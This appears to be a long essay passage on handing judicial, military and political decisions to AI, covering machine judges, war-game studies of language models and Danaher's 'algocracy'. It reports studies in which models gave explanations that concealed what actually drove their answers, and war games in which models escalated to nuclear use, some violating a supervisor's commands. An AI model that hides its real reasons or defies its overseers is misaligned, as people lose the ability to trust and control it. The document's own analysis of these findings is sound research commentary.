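In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely than human judges made the model a better judge or a worse one. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are for. A Washington Post article, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the difference shows either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or their superior wisdom.

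The outcome of a defendant's appeal shouldn't depend on whether he is likeable, and Volokh lists sympathy for legally irrelevant life stories among the prejudices that a machine could avoid. When judges are lenient towards sympathetic defendants, they treat unsympathetic ones who did the same thing worse by comparison.

Posner leans towards seeing judges' departures from the rules as wisdom. In an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that the model decided cases like a law student and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Few people would, but students lack more than a willingness to depart from the rules. They also lack, for example, experience of trials and of lawyers who mislead them, so their resemblance to the model on one measure doesn't show that formalism is what makes them unfit.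 A better argument is that a rule written for ordinary cases will sometimes give a terrible result, and experienced judges may have learned to notice when it does.

The judges in the war-crimes experiment may have been showing mercy, but they didn't say so. Their written reasons discussed precedent, policy and other legal considerations, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Mercy is hard to tell from favouritism when a judge conceals it, perhaps even from herself. A judge who wrote that the rule was too harsh in this case would have a much stronger claim to wisdom.

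The car crash experiment supports the merciful reading even less. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges, so it doesn't seem to explain the 52%. The two experiments therefore probably show different things. In the first, judges responded to something the model disregarded, while in the second many seem to have misapplied the law.

Formalism can also help a defendant. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial, based on a real case, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury. All three voted to acquit because there was too little evidence that the teenager had shared in the crime. In the real case, the judge had quickly convicted him, and an appeal failed. A single staged trial is weak evidence, but a defendant with a strict legal rule on his side, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, may want a judge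 who applies it literally.

Posner gave another reason for keeping human judges. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could argue about a model's ruling too, but nobody would have to defend it unless a court had made someone responsible for doing so.

### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges already use models for a narrower purpose, to help find the ordinary meaning of words. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a separate opinion, he proposed that judges consider models as one tool among several for such questions. In a later case, in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, Newsom asked three models what "physically restrained" means.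 Their answers consistently described it as requiring tangible force, which agreed with dictionaries and with his own intuition.

The English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew, put the paragraph in his judgment and called it "jolly useful", according to *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). Birss could check the answer because he had been about to write the same thing, but a judge who didn't already know the law couldn't check it that way.

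The best case for Newsom's proposal comes from an experiment by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams. They used a survey in which 2,800 English speakers said whether objects such as bicycles and ambulances were vehicles, which matters when applying a sign saying "no vehicles in the park". After trying several prompts, they settled on asking GPT how many of the survey's participants would call each object a vehicle. Its estimates were close enough to the survey results that they thought the method promising. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a researcher named Frederick argues that it is good that models are "prediction engines", as long as their training data reflect how people understand language.

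In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) dispute the claim that models are already "good enough" for judges to consider trusting them with this work. They object that the results are too brittle to rely on, and that nobody has shown the method measures legal meaning. The first objection has some experimental support. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, rephrased each one 2,000 times, and found that the answers varied with the wording.

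*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports, on the contrary, that different models given differently worded prompts mostly agree, and differ much less than people do. But their agreement doesn't make them right, and in the same article three models' answers to questions about ordinary meaning differed from the average human answer by between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points. A typical individual's answer differed from it by between 21 and 23. On those figures, asking a model is about as informative as asking one ordinary person, and a judge who wants to know the ordinary meaning needs answers from many people.

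In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) assume for the sake of argument that models could predict public opinion accurately, but they still object. Their argument has three parts.

1. A judge who uses a model still has to decide which context matters, and the people who built the model have made further choices that she can't see.
2. Judges define ordinary meaning as what *reasonable* readers would understand, and no survey can determine who is reasonable.
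3. Even a perfect poll would have no authority to decide what the law requires, because that is the court's job.

In the experiment on vehicles, Engel and McAdams could recognise a good prompt because they had a survey to compare it with. A judge interpreting a new word has no such survey, and she wouldn't need the model if she had one. Newsom asked for the general meaning of "physically restrained", but he might have received a different answer if he had asked whether a cashier facing a gun is physically restrained. Coan and Surden conclude that framing the prompt raises "most, if not all" of the old questions about how to interpret law. A judge who uses a model still exercises judgment when writing the prompt, as their "law of conservation of judgment" would predict.

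The choice of model can also affect the answer. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a large experiment on whether models advise people to keep a contract or to break it and pay damages, and treats choosing a model as a legal judgment. If one model's advice fits the view that a contract is a promise and another's fits the view that it is an option, a court that buys the second model takes a side in an old dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

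Much of this criticism applies equally to dictionaries. Pruss and Allen say so, since they mainly dispute the belief that judges can discover ordinary meaning as a fact. A judge can pick a convenient definition as easily as a convenient prompt. The choice is harder to notice with a model, because an answer computed from billions of words looks more objective than one judge's preference. Publishing the prompts would help, particularly if the judge settled on them before seeing any answers. Other people could then repeat the exercise with different wording and see how much the result had depended on the judge's choice.

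### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Volokh admitted that a machine judge's explanations "might not match the actual internal reasons" for its decisions. He didn't think this mattered, since human judges are opaque too. He wanted the program to give the most persuasive explanation rather than a true account of its workings. But Posner counts this possible mismatch among the main obstacles to replacing human judges.

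Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer without understanding everything inside the model. They add a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether it does, and then check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

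Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, and a hint in a quiz is not much like evidence in a case file. But a court can't assume that a model's written opinion reveals what produced the result. The opinion might discuss only the burglar's earlier convictions even if his address affected the sentence.

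Spamann and Klöhn in effect ran the same test on judges, who failed it. Changing the defendant changed many of their decisions, but the reasons they gave referred only to other things. GPT-4o did better in this particular experiment. Sympathy was irrelevant according to its answers, and had no clear effect on its decisions.

So unfaithful reasons alone don't favour human judges. A model also has the advantage that officials can test it before adopting it, by running thousands of files through it twice and changing only the defendant's name or address. The burglar's lawyer could ask for the same test on his client's file. The test wouldn't work on a judge, who would remember the case. Moor was right that justifications are evidence of competence, but a language model's justifications need to be checked against how its decisions change when the facts change.

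### What the law and courts allow

The European Union's right against solely automated decisions, whose moral basis Huq questioned, comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, except those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Criminal cases mostly fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.

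The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore fall under the rule on "solely" automated decisions even if a referee spends five minutes approving the program's recommendation. In 2025 the same court held that a person can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually* applied. A language model's persuasive account of its own decision would presumably not meet that standard unless someone had shown that it was accurate.

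The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, along with similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution. High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to courts.

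American law has no equivalent statute for federal courts, but Volokh thinks the Constitution would have to change before a machine could replace a federal judge. The Constitution requires judges to swear an oath and receive a salary, which suggests that it was written with human judges in mind. Interim guidance for the federal courts in 2025 warned against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. Guidance to judges in England and Wales allows some uses, such as summarising text, but holds judges personally responsible for what they issue in their names.

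These rules still leave much room for using models behind the scenes. Posner cited surveys in which a majority of federal judges reported some use of AI tools. Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that many courts around the world have begun to adopt automated adjudicators or judicial "employees". Such claims need checking case by case. In 2022, for instance, Estonia's justice ministry denied a widely repeated story that it was developing a robot judge.

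Private arbitration is more open to machines because the parties can agree on who will decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI arbitrator, at first for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts the award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe a system called Arbitrus that they say automates the whole process. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling Arbitrus, so buyers should want an independent comparison.

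Volokh expected machine judges to be used first in arbitration, where he thought the public could test them before any court adopted one. He suggested that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, and approve an arbitrator that passed. This would work well between two companies that had both read the contract. A customer who clicks "I agree" to buy a phone hasn't chosen a machine judge in the same sense, and the seller, who did choose it, will bring it many more disputes than she will.

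## Military command, from false alarms to war games with language models

A court can overturn an arbitrator's award or release a prisoner, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. Appeals and audits therefore protect leaders deciding whether to go to war, escalate or use nuclear weapons much less than they protect litigants, and those leaders may have only minutes to choose.

### The alarm of September 1983

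Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. The duty officer in the command bunker near Moscow was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel trained as an engineer. He had to tell his superiors what was happening, and they would have had very little time to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

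Petrov later said he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would take some minutes to come within its range. He recalled thinking the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but his superiors might have had the same doubts if he had passed the warning on. He is famous because he guessed correctly, and the same reasoning would have been disastrous if the Americans had chosen to begin an attack with five missiles. His one success doesn't show that officers judge alarms better than programs would.

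His reasons concerned American strategy and the quality of Soviet equipment, neither of which the satellites measured. They had little to do with compassion or with knowing what it is like to suffer. The case therefore gives more support to the worry that a program will miss whatever its designers left out than to Weizenbaum's claim that certain decisions require someone who has lived a human life.

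### What an alarm is worth

Arithmetic can reproduce much of Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. (All these figures are invented.) In 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. So the chance that an alarm means an attack is

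(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. An officer who hears that the sensor catches 99% of attacks, and concludes that an attack is 99% certain, has overestimated the danger a hundredfold. Here calculation counsels restraint, and a frightened person who skipped it might not.

The same calculation can include the small number of missiles. If 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing only five missiles makes the odds of an attack fifty times smaller. The chance drops from about 1% to about 1 in 5,000. A program could have worked this out too, if someone had thought to include information about how wars are likely to start.

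The answer depends heavily on the first figure, the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and some Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. An adviser who put the nightly chance at 1 in 1,000 would conclude from the same alarm that an attack was about 50% likely, and one who put it at 1 in 100 would conclude that it was 91% likely. The researchers who studied bail in New York could fit their program to hundreds of thousands of past cases, but no country has launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so there are none to fit here. The long record of formulas beating experts therefore gives little reason to trust a formula in this case.

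Somebody must also decide how much risk to bear. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, W the harm of waiting if it is, and L the harm of launching if it isn't. Launching is better only if

p × W > (1 − p) × L.

If the chance of a real attack is 1%, launching is justified only if waiting during a real attack would be at least 99 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A commander who mainly wants to save his missiles may judge waiting to be very bad. One who counts lives on both sides equally may see almost no harm in it, since retaliation rescues almost nobody from missiles already in flight. Sensors cannot supply these basic priorities, which are the kind Moor wanted people to set for themselves.

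### Weizenbaum's appeal to programmers

Weizenbaum's 1976 argument about Vietnam concerned officials who relied on systems they didn't understand. In *Nuclear Weapons – And the Simplest Truths*, published in Computers and People in 1987, he turned to the people who build such systems. He wrote that nobody could develop the weapons that threatened mass murder without the willing help of computer professionals. He concluded that they should find out what their work was for and ask whether they would serve that purpose with their own hands.

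Weizenbaum described a doctoral student who planned a program that would obey a child's spoken instructions to a cartoon kitten and bear. He then imagined the same technology in a fighter plane, as part of a "pilot's associate" that the American military was funding. The program reports a column of enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells it to destroy such targets in future without bothering him, and to record the action.

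The pilot has full authority over the weapons and delegates it in a one-sentence standing order. Nobody will look at the next column before the rockets hit it, even though a person is sitting in the cockpit. The pilot is still responsible, having given the order, and can answer for it.

Weizenbaum feared that technology might start a war unintentionally, but he also feared that statesmen might start one because they thought it their duty to push the button. The article doesn't argue that people, unlike computers, can be trusted with nuclear weapons. Weizenbaum also complained that his colleagues spoke naively of computers that decide and make judgments, though he had written in 1976 that computers could make judicial decisions.

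Weizenbaum again rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work, which he said would equally justify robbing a sleeping drunk. This is a good answer to someone who admits the work is wrong, but not to a programmer who thinks it makes war less likely. A general refusal to do military work would also have stopped people from building better warning satellites, and the alarm of 1983 was a failure of detection. Weizenbaum accepted that a state needs a military as a city needs a fire department, so he needed a way to tell which military projects were necessary.

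### Machines without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin pointed to an American military survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each planned use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. He expected such robots to behave better than people in limited situations, though not perfectly.

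Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, making a similar point about how humans decide who should live and who should die. She said "we're horrible at it" and asked whether it would be ethical to keep such decisions from machines that made them better.

This argument is strong for a nervous soldier at a checkpoint, whose orders specify fairly clearly whom he may shoot. It is much weaker for a head of government. The laws of war limit what she may attack, but they don't cover whether to give up a disputed province or wait ten more minutes for radar, so a governor that checks actions against rules has little to check in those decisions.

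Fear may also be useful in command. The strategist Kenneth Payne suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that intense fear underpinned how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, a leader who felt none might have been more dangerous. Revenge is a harder case, because nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate even when retaliating would save nobody. A machine with no desire for revenge would still carry out whatever retaliation policy someone had given it.

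Machines can also fail very badly. Practical Ethics gives the example of two pricing programs that kept reacting to each other's prices until a book about flies cost $23 million. Suppose a human adviser is wrong once in ten decisions and a machine once in 10,000. The machine is still the worse choice if its average mistake is more than 1,000 times as harmful as the human's. A difference that large is unlikely if the machine controls a single rifle, but possible if it controls a nuclear arsenal, especially if the other side's program is reacting to every move.

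### Language models at war

In an early test of how language models handle international crises, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models such as GPT-4 run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. It also describes similar findings for 12 later models, which sometimes launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands, and reports that models with better reasoning were no safer.

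Those models are now old, and their behaviour depended partly on how the war game was set up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical changes to such a game made the models escalate much less. That is reassuring about accidents, but it also means whoever writes a model's instructions strongly influences how warlike its advice is.

Payne tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. In each game, the players led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and the options ranged from complete surrender to strategic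 nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
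|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached it twice when a simulated accident raised the lower level of escalation it had picked. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes. In about 650 choices, no model made a concession, even when it was losing.

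Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 a great deal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in all games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadline may not explain the whole change because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it almost too peaceful.

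### One question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. Each model answered every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of its answers. No model recommended using them in more than 2% of its answers.

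Part of the gap between that rate and Payne's 95% arises because his figure is a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from each side reacting to the other's escalation. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe over a long crisis.

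The models' inconsistency is more worrying. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Kahneman and his coauthors complained that a defendant's sentence depends on the judge. Similarly, a model's advice could change from a conventional response to a nuclear threat when an aide asked the same question again. Consistency alone isn't enough, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

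The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. They recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because states have different doctrines, and the models sometimes cited them, including China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models' answers were more or less aggressive than officials' would have been. They also summarize an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

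A sillier influence is language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version the country was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. To separate the language of the question from the language of the reasoning, Touchent then kept the English question and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. (The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40%.)

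The model's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral cost or the loss of millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. In the original English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral reasoning may have prevented launches, or the model may have written moral reasons whenever it was already going to hold back. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

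### Whether a game tells us about a crisis

Touchent presented the task as an academic game in which the country's leaders expected to win, and designed it so that launching always won. The prompt didn't mention civilians. People do things in games that they would never do in life, so a person's decision to launch in this game would reveal little about how she would treat a real city, and the same may be true of a model's decision.

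Payne's rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Never conceding was partly good play under those rules, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models' character than it first appears.

These are good reasons not to read the percentages as forecasts. But the difference between a game and a crisis may be smaller for a model than for a person. A president in a real crisis can hear her generals' voices and think of her children, while a model receives text in both cases and would have to work out from it that the lives were real. Weizenbaum compared a running program to a game of chess because both are detached from the world, and the comparison fits a language model well here. Armies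 could give a model different instructions and better information than these researchers did, but they would have to test that version, and nobody can test it in a real nuclear crisis.

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The practical danger is that a model drafts the assessment or the list of options, and a person under pressure approves it.

### Ten seconds to object

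During the American-led invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, little training in a very complex system, and displays that were confusing and often wrong.

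An operator who can veto a launch and one who must order it are both "in the loop", but a veto is a weak form of human control because the missile launches if the operator does nothing. When the system needs an order to launch, the missiles stay where they are if the operator hesitates.

More time helps only if people use it to check. Cummings describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated directions despite having contrary evidence that they could have verified. Psychologists call this automation bias. People can also misread a machine that is working. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, but the display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so the crew had to work that out in their heads or on scratch pads. Arkin cites the same disaster as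 a case of people fitting the evidence to the attack they expected, and both explanations may be right.

Cummings worries that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. An officer who clicks on a recommended target is far from the victims and can also feel that the machine made the choice. She compares this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority told people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. 70% refused when they could see the stranger, but only 35% refused when he was out of sight.

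Milgram varied the distance to the victim and didn't test the effect of computers, so his results support only part of her claim. A president ordering a nuclear strike is thousands of miles from the victims whether or not a computer recommended it. The buffer probably matters more in the smaller decisions that lead up to that order, such as an analyst's choice to pass on a model's assessment unchanged.

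Holding people accountable for their decisions may help. In flight simulations, people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias and performed better overall. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible, since responsibility tends to spread out in a group. That might have worked for Petrov, but it would remove colleagues who could catch a mistake. Accountability is likely to work better for a Patriot crew than for a leader facing nuclear war, who may doubt that any inquiry will follow.

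A deadline can affect a model's advice as well as the officer who receives it. If models used in command behave as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games, one that has given cautious advice for months might recommend a nuclear strike in the final hour, when the officer has the least time to check the advice and, because of the model's record, the most reason to trust it.

### What governments have promised

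By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except Israel and North Korea had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel doesn't acknowledge having any. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system, although this may mean that officers have standing orders, not that a computer would launch the strike.

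Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That narrower wording would allow a model to judge whether an alarm was real, as long as a person gave the order. The American wording might also allow this if an officer read the model's report first.

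These are statements of policy, and other countries can't easily check them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody yet has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government that wants its enemies to believe it will retaliate may also have a reason to leave doubt about whether it could stop itself. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

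A government could keep most of these promises even if an officer approved a program's warning within ten seconds and the president then ordered a launch because of it. Promises about the conditions under which people decide would be more useful. Governments could promise that no weapon will launch by default, that leaders will wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack, and that officers will record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Petrov had some reason to doubt his satellites because he knew how they worked and had an idea of what a real attack would look like. An officer who learned both from the same program would have much less basis for doubting its warning.

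## Political decisions and the choice of goals

Most political decisions allow more time than a missile warning does. A cabinet with months to decide can check every step of a program's arithmetic, but even correct arithmetic may not settle the choice, because ministers often disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

### How much safety counts

Suppose a cabinet is choosing between two ways of reducing crime. Policy X puts cameras on every street and scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on liberty. Policy Y hires more patrol officers and scores 0.5 on safety and 0.8 on liberty. A program multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. (All the numbers are invented.)

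| Weight on safety | Weight on liberty | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Policy Y scores higher with equal weights, but policy X scores higher once the weight on safety passes 5/9, or about 0.56. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so two ministers can agree about everything cameras do and still want different policies because they weight safety differently.

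Somebody also has to choose what scores of 0 and 1 stand for. Suppose the liberty scale runs from the worst plan under discussion to the best, and a minister adds a plan for a nightly curfew. Extending the scale to include the curfew might shrink the gap between X and Y on liberty from 0.5 to 0.25. X would then win even with equal weights, though nobody wants the curfew and the cameras have not changed.

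A defender of the program can reply that ministers also weigh safety against liberty, but without stating the weights. A minister who backs the cameras is acting as if safety had a weight above 0.56, even if she has never thought of a number. If the government publishes a weight of 0.6, the opposition can ask why it isn't 0.5 and point out that 0.5 would have changed the result. A speech about striking the right balance is much harder to challenge. This is an advantage of calculation, provided people remember that somebody chose the 0.6. Readers who see the figure in an official report can easily mistake it for something experts discovered.

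### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct weight to publish. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option could be better than one of them but not better than the other.

A minister might think neither X nor Y is better. Engineers then improve the cameras a little, raising X's safety score to 0.91. If she had thought the two policies exactly equal, she should now prefer X, but she may well find the choice as hard as before. A weighted sum can't represent her view, because it always either ranks one policy higher or treats them as equal. With a weight of 5/9, both policies originally score 0.633, so any improvement to X gives it the higher total.

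The minister may only be unsure, and more thought would show her which policy is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued instead that such options can be "on a par", which is different from being equal. An observer would struggle to tell whether the options are on a par or the minister is unsure, since she hesitates in either case.

A program can partly allow for this. Officials could give it a range of weights on safety, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and have it recommend a policy only if that policy wins across the whole range. It would then recommend neither X nor Y. Improving the cameras would not change that, because it lowers the weight at which X starts to win only from 0.56 to 0.55, which is still within the range. This seems a fair account of the minister's position, but the cabinet still has to act on crime.

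Incommensurability doesn't show that ministers choose better than programs. If the reasons favour neither policy, a minister's choice is no more correct than a coin toss. But she has the authority to choose, because voters gave her that job and can take it away.

Raz also thought that refusing to put a price on some things is part of valuing them. Someone who would sell a friendship for enough money hasn't understood friendship, and a court shouldn't consider how much someone would pay for a guilty verdict. This argument doesn't extend very far, since governments regularly put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to improve.

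### Danaher on rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2016) makes an argument about authority. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. This does not require a machine to seize power, and a tax office whose software picks the people to audit is already a small example.

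Danaher's argument about algorithms adapts one about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund. If a government is legitimate because it gets good results, and some people know better than others how to get them, then it seems those people should rule. Estlund rejected this conclusion, arguing that a government also owes people a justification they can understand. Danaher's version has three steps.

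1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The warehouse wastes less, but unrelated products sit side by side, and workers can't find anything unless the software plots their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works.

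Danaher thinks that telling citizens only the purpose of a program, such as that the tax program looks for likely evaders, fails to treat them as moral equals. They must also be able to examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though not every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep programs secret, learning programs generate rules that even their makers struggle to interpret, and any new program usually works together with many older ones, so nobody can trace a result to a single source. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* compares such programs with older bureaucracies, whose workings were much more visible even though they reached less deeply into people's lives.

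The first step of the argument is demanding. Few citizens can follow a central bank's forecasts or the annexes to a trade treaty, yet most people don't think this makes the bank or the treaty illegitimate. Danaher regards our present dependence on experts as a compromise that we should probably overcome if we could. On that view, algorithms worsen an old problem, though some would ease it, since any voter could recalculate the cabinet's decision about cameras by hand. The argument is therefore strong against opaque programs, including language models, but not against calculation in general.

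Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies. He argues that if officials review the program's decisions, either nobody will understand them or only specialists will, and power will pass to the specialists. He also considered giving citizens AI assistants to explain the government's programs, a version of which anyone with a chatbot can now try. He feared that people would simply defer to the assistant, as the best human partners of chess computers had learned to do. That fear is reasonable for someone who reads only the assistant's summary, but a journalist who uses the assistant to find a suspicious clause and then reads the clause herself is better informed than she was before.

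He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Torturing witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate, and a respectful procedure that led to terrible decisions wouldn't be acceptable either. So citizens also have to choose how much weight to give understanding relative to better results.

### What delegation could offer

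The best argument for handing decisions to a program is probably that it could reduce corruption. A program has none of the relatives, debts and party loyalties that can sway officials who award contracts. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption* quotes Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, as saying it was hard to be entirely fair in "a country of cousins". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that standard procedures leave less room for patronage and personal discretion.

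A program with fixed rules would also give identical bids identical scores. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may dislike automated decisions because they expect human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build the same biases into a program, but it is a good reason to ask who objects to automation and what they might lose from it.

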